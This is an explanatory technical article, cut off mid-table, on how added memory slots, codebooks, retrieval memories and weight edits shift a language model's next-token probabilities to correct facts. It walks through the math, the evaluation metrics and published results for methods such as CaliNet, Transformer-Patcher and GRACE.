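# Adding parameters or editing existing weights to change a language model's next-token probabilities

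## What sets next-token probabilities, and where can they be changed?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Together, the probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, the program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the distribution using a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed afterward, even if they cause the model to make errors.

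Pretrained language models get a fair number of facts wrong. In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) took facts from a public collection and compared the probability that Google's T5 model assigned to the right answer after a true prompt ("X is the subclass of") and after contradictory ones ("X is the parent class of"). They counted a fact as not learned if the right answer was less probable after the true prompt than it was, on average, after the contradictory ones. By that measure, the smaller of their two T5 models failed on about half the facts.

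Two ways to correct a fact in a language model, such as a country's capital, take less compute than retraining the model from scratch: adding new trainable parameters while leaving the existing weights unchanged, or overwriting a few of the existing weights. Both aim to change the next-token distribution for some inputs and not for others, so it helps to know how a model computes that distribution.

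### From prompt to probabilities

Dong and colleagues use the prompt "The capital of Sri Lanka is" as an illustration. They give Kotte as the correct answer, though Colombo, the largest city, is a natural mistake. The model is a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models.

First the model replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table (768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2). This vector is the starting value of the hidden state at that token's position. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, each of which has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, one layer does this to a hidden state $h$:

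$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(h_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "is", the attention block scores the relevance of every position up to and including that one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of vectors computed from those positions to the hidden state. This brings information from "capital" and "Sri Lanka" into a hidden state that began as only the vector for "is". The feed-forward layer (FFN) then processes each position separately.

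Each block adds its output to the hidden state, making it a running sum that the interpretability literature calls the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that after the last block, the hidden state equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks.

Only the last position's final hidden state, $h_L$, matters for the next token. The model multiplies it by an output embedding matrix, which has one vector $e_w$ for each token $w$. The result is a raw score for each token, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

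$$z_w = e_w \cdot h_L, \qquad p_w = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply inside each layer and again just before the output. A logit would otherwise be exactly the sum of one contribution from each block, but the rescaling depends on the whole vector, so splitting the logit this way is only approximate. Researchers still use the method, which they call direct logit attribution. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in factual recall, they often find one layer supplying most of the boost for the correct token.

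### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

In principle one could intervene anywhere along this path. Most work on changing facts goes for the feed-forward layers, partly because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters and partly because of an influential way of reading them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the layer's formula, which (without bias terms) is two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them:

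$$\text{FFN}(h) = \text{act}(hK^\top)V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \text{act}(h \cdot k_i)$$

Each key $k_i$ and its value $v_i$ form a memory slot. The key's dot product with the hidden state measures how well the current text matches some pattern. The resulting coefficient $m_i$ sets how much of $v_i$ the layer adds to the running sum.

Graduate students examined 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They read the 25 text snippets that activated each key most and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

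What a value vector does to the output follows from the softmax formula. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the probability of token $w$ after one slot has made its contribution as

$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot h)\cdot \exp(m_i \, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

So each slot multiplies every token's unnormalised probability by some factor. The dot product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed by the weights and ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the value vector promotes each token. The coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input and scales the effect. In GPT-2, the tokens that one value vector promotes most include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

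They also used this idea to make GPT-2 less toxic. They picked ten value vectors that favoured words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. But the model got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3 (lower is better). That is about what one would expect, since the change applies to every input, including those that would not have led to toxic text.

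The evidence that individual slots hold individual facts is patchy. The memory formula can't establish this, because it is just algebra and would hold for a network with random weights. In the 2020 experiments, researchers compared the token each value vector ranked highest with the token that followed the text best matching its key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers the match rate reached about 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would give. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 slots, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single slot, which suggests that a layer's prediction is usually a blend of many slots.

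Those models are small and old. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, comparing feed-forward slots with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activity into readable features. On Llama-3.1-8B, simple classifiers detected a property of the text with an accuracy of 0.876 from the feed-forward activations and 0.879 from the autoencoder's. A randomly initialised version of the model scored 0.837 on the same test, so the result is weak evidence about stored knowledge. Modern models also use a gated feed-forward layer (SwiGLU), in which an extra matrix helps set the coefficients. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, and the paper cites earlier work showing that the key-value interpretation also applies to these layers.

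*Darkness Visible* (2026) disputes the idea that facts are held in single slots called "knowledge neurons". It found that the interpretable ones in GPT-2 did routing work, and that whatever knowledge the layer held was spread over about 3,040 others that could not be interpreted one by one. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) list a rival hypothesis that attention matters more than feed-forward layers for storing knowledge. They also list work that traces facts through both. In that work, early feed-forward layers enrich the representation of the subject, and later attention layers extract the attribute. Changing a model's output doesn't require a theory of how knowledge is stored, only a vector that raises the right logit when added to the running sum on the right inputs.

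### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Colombo", "Kotte" and "Kandy", and their logits after the prompt are 2, 1 and 0. An intervention then adds 2 to the logit for "Kotte" and leaves the other two unchanged.

| | Colombo | Kotte | Kandy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits after | 2 | 3 | 0 |
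| Probabilities after | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies that token's odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. Because the probabilities must sum to one, "Colombo" and "Kandy" both lose probability even though their logits don't change. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

The usual measure of how far the whole distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. From old probabilities $p$ to new probabilities $q$ it is

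$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

Here the three terms are roughly 0.63 for "Colombo", −0.26 for "Kotte" and 0.08 for "Kandy", which add up to 0.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Zero would mean no change. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the KL divergence as the average extra log loss from using the new distribution to predict tokens drawn from the old one. The KL divergence from new to old is different, at 0.47 nats.

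KL divergence weights each token by its old probability, so it can be small even when an unlikely token's logit changes a lot. If "Kotte" had started at a probability of 0.001, the same addition of 2 would have multiplied its odds by the same 7.4 but produced a divergence of only about 0.004 nats. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between equally valid numbers, reports that a substantial shift in log-odds added little to the KL divergence when the affected options had almost no probability.

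The KL divergence doesn't directly show whether the model's top token has changed, but a small enough divergence guarantees that it hasn't. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* proves that if the top token's probability exceeds the runner-up's by $m$, any change with a divergence below $m^2/2$ leaves it on top. In the example, $m$ is 0.42, so the guarantee covers changes up to about 0.09 nats. A larger change can also leave the top token in place. Adding 1 to the logit for "Colombo", which is already the top token, produces a divergence of 0.10 nats but only increases its lead.

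Real vocabularies would probably split a name like "Kotte" into several tokens, but a single next-token distribution still seems worth close attention for short factual answers. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tested models with altered facts by forcing each one to begin its answer with the token the original model would have used, then letting it continue freely. The continuations agreed with the original model's far more often than the altered models' unforced first tokens had.

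### Two families of method

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted methods by whether they leave the original parameters unchanged. Papers from 2026, such as *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, still use this division.

An added-parameter method freezes the original weights and trains new parameters alongside them. T-Patcher adds one feed-forward slot for each mistake it corrects, CaliNet adds a small block of slots, and GRACE keeps a growing codebook of stored vectors. A weight edit changes the model's existing parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta$, so the model stays the same size. ROME rewrites one feed-forward matrix to insert one fact, and MEMIT extends this approach to many facts at once. Some methods fit both descriptions, especially LoRA adapters, which can be trained as added parameters and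 later merged into the original weights.

In the key-value formula, adding a slot adds the term $m_{\text{new}} v_{\text{new}}$ to the sum, while changing an existing value vector by $\delta$ adds $m_i \delta$. On a single input these terms can be identical, in which case the rest of the model computes the same output, but they differ on other inputs. An existing slot already responds to a range of texts, so a change to its value vector affects all of them. A new slot has its own key, and which texts it affects depends on how selective that key is.

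Prompting and retrieval change next-token probabilities without editing weights or adding trainable parameters. If a user or a search system puts "The capital of Sri Lanka is Kotte" before the question, attention carries that information to the position where the model predicts the answer. Yao and colleagues group these approaches with the added-parameter methods because all of them preserve the original weights, but the practical trade-offs differ. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that memory inside the model avoids the overhead of retrieval but makes it harder to trace a fact to its source or delete it precisely. SERAC combines retrieval with added parameters by storing its edits as text and training a separate small model to answer from them. Yao and colleagues group it with the retrieval methods, and *BetaEdit* (2026) groups it with the added modules.

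### How researchers score a change

Papers on this subject often use the same four tests. The first three examples below suppose that someone has changed the model's answer from "Colombo" to "Kotte". The last comes from Yao and colleagues, who changed a model's answer about which university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan.

| Test | What it measures | Example of a pass |
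|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the model gives the new answer to the prompt it was changed on | "The capital of Sri Lanka is" → "Kotte" |
| Generality | How often it gives the new answer to paraphrases | "Sri Lanka has its capital in" → "Kotte" |
| Locality | How often its answers to unrelated prompts stay as they were | "The capital of Peru is" → "Lima", as before |
| Portability | How often it uses the new fact correctly in further inferences | Which city did Humphrey live in as a student? → Ann Arbor, no longer Dublin |

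Papers use different names for the criteria used to evaluate edits. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls reliability "efficacy" and extends "generalization" to include unseen complex tasks, so its meaning overlaps with portability. Other papers call locality "specificity".

The standard formulas are averages over yes-or-no outcomes. For reliability, with an edited prompt $x_e$ and desired answer $y_e$, it is

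$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y f_{\theta'}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}\big]$$

in words, the fraction of edits after which the new answer comes out on top. Locality replaces $y_e$ with whatever the model answered before, a definition that *ROSE* (2026) still uses. Two things follow that are easy to miss. An old answer that was wrong and stays wrong counts as a success for locality. And a distribution can move a good deal without the score registering it: if "Lima" drops from 0.95 to 0.55 and remains the favourite, locality is perfect and the KL divergence is not zero.

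A method that does well on one of these tests can also do badly on another. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several methods on models that take images as well as text. GRACE had near-perfect locality but very little generality. IKE, which retrieves examples and adds them to the prompt, had near-perfect generality but did poorly on locality. Portability, which measures whether a change carries over to its consequences, was low for every method, between 7% and 28%. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the field traditionally scored only reliability, generality and locality, and added portability tests later.

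The results of such comparisons also depend on whether edits accumulate. Yao and colleagues explain that experimenters by default make one change, score the model and undo the change before making the next. In sequential editing, the changes stay in, as they would for anyone maintaining a model over months. This is a much harder test for weight edits. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, ROME performed well through 10 successive edits, but its performance had degraded by the 100th.

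## How do added memory slots shift the next-token distribution?

An added memory slot leaves the existing weights unchanged, and if its key never matches, the model's output is the same as without the slot. In practice, keys also match inputs they shouldn't, which makes slots a less safe way to change a fact than they appear. The two early slot methods, CaliNet and Transformer-Patcher, differ mainly in how they handle these unwanted matches. Their original experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models with 110 to 770 million parameters. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the scores are outdated, but the arithmetic is the same at any size.

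### CaliNet: one small block for many facts

CaliNet comes from the paper by Dong and colleagues that supplied the Sri Lanka example. Their test for wrong facts, described earlier in words, is a ratio. For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a correct object $o$, it is

$$\text{CKA}(s,r,o) = \frac{P(o \mid s, r) + \alpha}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\big[P(o \mid s, r')\big] + \alpha}$$

where $r'$ ranges over contradictory relations (three per relation, written by hand) and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant. A ratio below 1 counts as a wrong fact.

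Checking whether the right answer ranks first, the more obvious test, fails when there are several right answers. T5's top guesses for a country bordering Germany were France, Russia and Austria, so a test expecting "Czech Republic" would mark it wrong, while it passes comfortably on the ratio, at 4.45. Ranking can also be too generous. T5 put "Hindu" first when asked which religion the philosopher Adi Shankara was affiliated with, but also when asked which religion he was against, and it narrowly fails on the ratio, at 0.98. However, the contradictory prompts can inflate the ratio. It averaged an implausible 13.92 for native languages, because prompts like "X is teaching" fit so many languages that the right one gets little probability.

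To correct the facts that fail, CaliNet attaches a second, much smaller feed-forward layer beside an existing one and adds the two outputs:

$$\text{FFN}'(H) = \text{FFN}(H) + \text{GELU}(H\tilde{K}^\top)\tilde{V}$$

$H$ contains the hidden states from the attention block, GELU is a smooth activation function, and $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{V}$ contain the new keys and values. Dong and colleagues used 64 slots for 100 facts. In the smaller T5 model, each key and each value has 768 numbers, so the slots add about 98,000 parameters to a model of 220 million.

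The block sits in the last layer of T5's decoder, the half of the model that generates text. Only the final rescaling and the output embedding come after it, so each slot affects the logits almost directly. In tests of the block in each decoder layer in turn, later layers worked better, and the last two were about equally good.

The training data are short sentences with a blank. For the fact that Obama was born in Hawaii, these include "Obama is originally from ___" and "___ was born in Hawaii". Each fact has more than five such paraphrases. The test uses sentence patterns that never appear in training, so the scores measure generality more than reliability. Gradient descent adjusts only $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{V}$. For comparison, Dong and colleagues also trained all of T5's weights on the same sentences.

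| T5-base, 100 facts | Untouched | CaliNet | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 0 | 0.1M | 220M |
| Facts failing the ratio test | 48.1% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Exact answers on new sentence patterns | 0.6% | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| Perplexity on randomly masked test sentences | 89 | 54 | 117 |

CaliNet gets most of the benefit of full retraining while training about 0.05% as many parameters. The perplexity gap was wider on the larger T5 model, where perplexity was 44 with CaliNet and 477 with full retraining.

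Dong and colleagues use perplexity to check general language ability, but they measure it on the test sentences with random stretches blanked out, so it doesn't show how CaliNet changes predictions on text unrelated to the 100 facts. They call CaliNet's effect on perplexity small, but a fall from 89 to 54 is a sizable improvement, perhaps because the slots had trained on other sentences about the same facts. Nothing in CaliNet's training objective preserves predictions on unrelated text.

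Added slots can handle more facts than there are slots, so slots and facts don't correspond one to one. With 16 slots, the model got 72% of 100 facts exactly right, but only 18% of 1,000. With 256 slots, it got 83% of the 100 and 71% of the 1,000, or about 700 facts. Going up to 3,072 slots added about two points at most. Capacity runs out gradually as the number of facts grows, and Dong and colleagues report a perfect score for 10 facts and a little over 60% for 5,000.

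They also traced how the slots change individual predictions by converting the hidden state after each of the last four layers into a ranking of tokens. They used two prompts, one about the profession of Alice Hollister, with "film actress" as the right answer, and one about the language of a publication called Le Matin, with "francophone" as the right answer.

| | Top tokens without CaliNet | Top tokens with CaliNet |
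|---|---|---|
| Alice Hollister | lawyer, writer, nurse, doctor, journalist | film, Film, films, filmmaker, movie |
| Le Matin | English, French, Italian, original, interpret | francophone, French, L, Franco, theatre |

Before the slots act, T5's top predictions are common words that fit the grammar, and the last four original layers barely reorder them. The slots then raise the probabilities of many related tokens at once, as expected from adding a single vector that has a high dot product with many similar embeddings. Dong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that CaliNet corrects the fact and doesn't just memorise a string. That seems fair for "film" and "movie", but "theatre" is an odd token to promote for Le Matin, and it also appears further down the new list for Alice Hollister. Possibly the two facts share a slot and one is affecting the predictions for the other, though two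 examples aren't enough to tell.

The corrected facts helped only a little with answering questions. Dong and colleagues took 81 questions that T5 had got wrong in a public question set, trained CaliNet on facts mentioning the same people and places, and then fine-tuned the model to answer questions. The model then answered 10.8% of the 81 correctly. Its score on the remaining questions fell from 32.4% to 31.7%, so its overall score barely changed, from 29.9% to 30.1%. This may be partly because a fact can mention the right person without containing the answer.

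### Transformer-Patcher: one slot per mistake

CaliNet needs its list of facts in advance, but a company running a model finds mistakes one at a time. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is designed for that case. Each time the model gets something wrong, the method adds one slot, called a patch, to the last feed-forward layer and trains only that patch. In text generation, it adds a patch for each wrong token, up to five per answer.

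A patch has a key $k_p$, a value $v_p$ and a single number $b_p$, its bias. If $q$ is the hidden state entering the layer, then

$$\text{FFN}_p(q) = \text{FFN}(q) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = \text{act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$$

The key and bias together draw a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. On one side the patch is on, and on the other it is off or nearly so. The value determines what happens to the logits when it is on. Training has to get the boundary between the mistake and everything else, and it uses three losses to do so:

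$$\ell = \ell_e + \ell_a + 10\,\ell_m$$

The edit loss $\ell_e$ is the ordinary training loss on the corrected answer, and it mostly shapes the patch's value. The activation loss is $\ell_a = \exp(-q_e \cdot k_p - b_p)$, where $q_e$ is the hidden state at the mistake. It shrinks as the patch responds more strongly to $q_e$. Without it, the patch could be inactive on the mistake it was added to fix.

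The memory loss $\ell_m$ instead discourages the patch from activating on other inputs. Huang and colleagues store 40,000 hidden states from those inputs, compute $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ for each, and penalise the thousand largest results if they rise above −3. At −3 the activation function's output has a magnitude of only about 0.004, so the patch is effectively off. A second term encourages a clear margin between the response to the mistake and the responses to the stored states. The method can use so many states because storing them takes much less computation than storing text and running it through the model again.

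The last layer is a convenient place for a patch because no later layer can undo its effect. Patches in the bottom two layers of BART's decoder didn't work at all. Moving the patch from the third layer to the last raised the success rate on paraphrases from 0.74 to 0.81.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two small models. BERT, with 110 million parameters, judged whether claims were true, and BART, with 139 million, answered factual questions. They fed each model a stream of examples, corrected each mistake as it came up, and kept all the corrections in place. Each run needed about 63 corrections for BERT and 139 for BART. On BERT, every correction worked and lasted to the end of the run, the model judged 82% of paraphrases correctly, and accuracy on unrelated test claims did not change. The table gives the results for BART. "Accuracy kept" is the final model's accuracy on unrelated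 test questions divided by the original model's.

| BART, question answering | Mistake fixed | Paraphrases right | Fixes still working at the end | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.910 |
| MEND | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| KE | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Transformer-Patcher, no memory loss | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.154 |

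MEND and KE are hypernetworks, separate networks trained in advance to turn a mistake into a change to the model's weights. Both did well in their own papers, which tested one edit at a time. Here, with edits made one after another, they worked for the first few and then badly damaged the model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hypernetworks having learned to edit the original weights, which have changed after several edits. They tried retraining the hypernetworks after every edit, but that takes hours each time.

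They also ran all the available mistakes through each model as one long stream. BART needed 2,308 corrections, fewer than the 2,766 mistakes it would have made without any, so some patches must have prevented later errors. At the end, 97% of the fixes still worked, but the share of accuracy kept had fallen to 0.948. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the old outputs kept more accuracy, 0.974, but only 14% of its fixes still worked.

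Each patch adds 1,537 numbers (a key, a value and a bias), so the model grows with every mistake corrected. After its long run, BERT was 1.4% larger, and BART, which often needed several patches per answer, was 4.5% larger. Huang and colleagues suggest periodically fine-tuning the model on the accumulated mistakes and discarding the patches.

One correction took 7.1 seconds for BERT and 18.9 seconds for BART on a single V100 graphics card. With 10,000 stored states instead of 40,000, the times fell to 4.7 and 12.4 seconds. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues found that the method took about three minutes per edit and was the slowest of the nine they timed.

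### Frozen weights don't protect other outputs

The last row of the table is the most useful result in the paper. Without the memory loss, the BART model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 15.4% of its original value, from 23.1% to roughly 3.6%, even though every original weight was intact. The patches activated on questions they had nothing to do with, and the vectors they added to the sum overrode the original weights' contribution to the output. Freezing those weights guarantees that removing the patches undoes the damage.

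The same row has the best score on paraphrases, 0.94 against 0.82 for the full method, because a patch that responds to nearly everything also responds to paraphrases. Generality and locality trade off here because both depend on where the key and bias put the boundary.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the memory loss with a more familiar safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, the results were worse. The share of accuracy kept on BART was 0.710, and a patch's average response to its own mistake was 1.12, compared with 6.78 under the memory loss. The easiest way to keep the outputs close to the old ones is to make the patch respond weakly to every input, including the mistake it should correct.

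Tests on larger models bear this out, though the numbers vary. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-J on CounterFact, a benchmark that uses false statements as edits so that the model can't already have the answer. Transformer-Patcher made every edit successfully and got 84% of the paraphrases right, but its locality was only 8.4%, compared with 96.2% on another benchmark, ZsRE. The difference probably comes from what each benchmark counts as unrelated. ZsRE checks questions from a different dataset, while CounterFact checks facts of the same kind as the edited one, whose hidden states are likely to be close by. CaliNet, which is trained without a memory loss, did worse on both benchmarks, with locality of 2.7% on CounterFact and 12.0% on ZsRE and less than 1% of the paraphrases right on either.

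Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, ran Transformer-Patcher on GPT-J and CounterFact again and got nearly the reverse result, with locality at 87.8% and generality at only 31.9%. Different training settings could easily explain this, since a stricter boundary raises locality and lowers generality. Either way, a locality figure for this method doesn't mean much without the generality figure.

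Their results on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, show that patching helped with reworded questions but barely helped with questions that require inference. On ZsRE, where the paraphrases are simple rewordings, Transformer-Patcher raised the generality score from 38.0% to 86.8%. On MQuAKE, where the questions require an inference from the edited fact, the unedited model scored 25.0% and the patched model 25.3%. The patch changes the output token at positions that resemble the original mistake. A question that depends on the fact indirectly produces a different hidden state, so the patch has no effect.

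### Adding straight to the logits

If a slot in the last layer acts almost directly on the logits, one could skip the layer and change the output itself. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, did this with a lookup table in place of trained parameters. Their method, kNN-LM, runs a model once over a large body of text and stores a pair for every token: the hidden state entering the last feed-forward layer, and the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the 1,024 stored states nearest to the current one, gives closer neighbours more weight, and adds up the weights for each next token. That gives a second distribution, which it mixes with the model's own:

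$$p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, perplexity on a standard Wikipedia test fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, even though the table held only text that the model had already trained on. The gains were largest for rare patterns such as names and facts. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a table of 3 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 reached by a model trained on all 3 billion.

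Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *MLP Memory* that a table for 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes, and that searching it slows down the prediction of every token. They replaced the search with a module of a billion parameters, about 4 gigabytes, trained to take in the hidden state and output the distribution that the search would have produced. That distribution is then mixed with the original model's, as before. This method therefore adds parameters again, while the original model stays frozen.

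Mixing has a drawback that Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, set out to fix. Wei and colleagues' module learns to imitate the search without any reference to what the frozen model already predicts, so it can talk over a correct answer. Han and colleagues' version, ResMem, uses the same kind of module but adds its output $s$ to the frozen model's logits $z_B$ and trains on the result:

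$$z = z_B + \gamma s$$

During training, $\gamma$ is 1. To create the training target, the researchers use a keyword search to find passages related to each stretch of Wikipedia text, put them before the text, and save the frozen model's 64 most probable next tokens at every position. The memory module is trained to bring the same model's predictions without the passages as close as possible to this target. The loss combines the KL divergence from the target with the usual loss on the actual next token.

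If $\tilde{p}$ is the combined target, the gradient with respect to $s$ is $\text{softmax}(z_B + s) - \tilde{p}$. Where the frozen model already matches the target, the gradient is zero as long as $s$ is, and the module learns to add nothing. Where it doesn't match, the ideal addition is $\log \tilde{p} - z_B$ plus a constant. With that addition, the final distribution for any $\gamma$ is

$$p(w) \propto p_B(w)^{1-\gamma}\,\tilde{p}(w)^{\gamma}$$

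where $p_B$ is the frozen model's distribution. This makes it easy to work out when the memory changes the answer. Suppose the model prefers "Colombo" to "Kotte" by $m_B$ in log-odds, and the target prefers "Kotte" by $m_T$. The answer flips when $\gamma m_T > (1-\gamma) m_B$. In the earlier three-token example $m_B$ was 1, so at $\gamma = 0.3$ the target has to favour "Kotte" by odds of about 10 to 1. If the model had instead given "Colombo" 95% and "Kotte" 1%, the target would need odds of about 41,000 to 1.

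In a mixture, the top token depends on differences in probability, which can never exceed 1. So once $\lambda$ is above one half, a memory that puts all its probability on "Kotte" makes it the most likely token, no matter how confident the model was. A small $\lambda$ prevents this, but it also limits how many errors the memory can repair. Overconfident memories are a concern because kNN targets are very sharp. Han and colleagues found that a single token had at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions, compared with 24% for the model reading passages and 22% for the model on its own.

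ResMem raised Mistral-7B's mean F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 32.83 to 34.48 on 38,627 questions from five datasets. The largest gain, 2.8 points, was on questions that combine two or more facts. These gains are modest for a method that added 1.54 billion parameters, more than a fifth of the model's size. Generation took 8.6% longer in batches of 16 and 16.3% longer with one prompt at a time.

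Behind the average are answers that changed in both directions.

| | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResMem | 704 | 381 | 323 |
| MLP Memory | 633 | 482 | 151 |

ResMem made more than one correct answer wrong for every two wrong answers it fixed. The frozen model had about 11,600 correct answers, so ResMem lost roughly 3% of them, again without changing any old weights. Most of ResMem's lead over MLP Memory comes from making fewer correct answers wrong.

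It is less clear how much of that is due to adding logits instead of mixing probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Han and colleagues trained both kinds of module on the same targets. The additive one preserved more correct answers (96.1% against 94.1%) but repaired fewer errors (1.5% against 2.3%), and the 0.12-point difference in F1 was too small to distinguish from zero. Han and colleagues attribute ResMem's extra repairs to the better targets. Oddly, those targets come from putting retrieved passages in the prompt, which lowered Mistral's exact-match score on general factual questions by 5.4 points when used directly.

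ResMem uses one value of $\gamma$ for every token in a dataset, although its addition changes the top token at only about 4% of steps. Han and colleagues trained a small classifier to switch ResMem off where it was likely to do harm, using signals such as how confident each distribution was. This changed the mean exact-match score by 0.07 points. *MemSFT* (2026) instead trains a router that sets the mixing weight separately for each token.

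## How does an added module know when to act?

An added module needs a gate, which is a rule or learned function that determines which inputs the module acts on. In Transformer-Patcher, each slot's own key and bias act as the gate, while other methods use a separate one. These methods differ in what the gate compares and how they set its threshold. Those choices largely determine whether a correction applies to paraphrases and how much it changes other answers.

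### A codebook with a radius around each key

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes a gate based on distance. The method, GRACE, attaches a codebook to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made a mistake, the value is a learned vector, and the radius sets how close another hidden state must be to the key to count as a match.

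For a new prompt, GRACE measures the Euclidean distance from the incoming hidden state $h$ to every key and finds the nearest one, $k_i$, with value $v_i$ and radius $\epsilon_i$. Then

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert h - k_i \rVert < \epsilon_i \\ \text{layer}(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In models that generate text, the value replaces the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt.

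The codebook starts empty. What happens when someone corrects a mistake depends on how far its hidden state is from the nearest key.

| Situation | What GRACE does |
|---|---|
| The distance is more than the nearest key's radius plus a default radius, or there are no keys yet | Adds an entry with the default radius and trains its value for up to 100 steps to produce the right answer |
| The distance is smaller, and the nearest entry already gives the right answer | Expands that entry's radius by the default amount, which is enough to cover the new hidden state |
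| The distance is smaller, but the nearest entry gives a different answer | Splits the space by adding an entry and setting both radii to half the distance between the two keys |

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three streams of real mistakes, keeping every correction in place.

| Test | Edits | Keys | Score on the edits at the end | Score on the original task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
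| ZsRE questions (T5, 60M parameters), F1 | 1,000 | 137 | 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| SCOTUS court documents (BERT, 110M), accuracy | 381 | 252 | 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.81 |
| False biographies (GPT-2 XL, 1.5B), perplexity (lower is better) | 1,392 | 1,341 | 7.1 | 16.0 → 15.8 |

GRACE needs fewer keys when the edits have more in common. The 1,000 ZsRE edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, and questions with the same answer can share a key, so 137 keys were enough. In the biography test, each edit replaced a false sentence written by GPT-3 with the matching sentence from Wikipedia. These corrections were all different, so GRACE stored a key for nearly every one. This is close to pure memorisation, but it lowered the perplexity of the Wikipedia sentences from 132.7 to 7.1. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 28.1 and raised perplexity on general web text from 16 to 1,449.

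In the SCOTUS test, BERT had to sort Supreme Court documents into topics after the labelling rules had changed. With GRACE, its accuracy on the original test documents fell from 0.99 to 0.81. GRACE doesn't change BERT's weights, so the whole loss must come from documents that fell within the radius of a key that didn't suit them. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy further, to 0.52.

### Just inside and just outside a radius

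Suppose someone has used GRACE to change the answer to "The capital of Sri Lanka is" from "Colombo" to "Kotte". Two other prompts produce hidden states near the stored key. The hidden state for the paraphrase "Sri Lanka has its capital in" is 0.52 from the key, and the one for "The largest city in Sri Lanka is", for which "Colombo" is correct, is 0.58 from it. The table shows what a user would see with three different radii.

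| Prompt | Distance | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.55 | Radius 0.60 |
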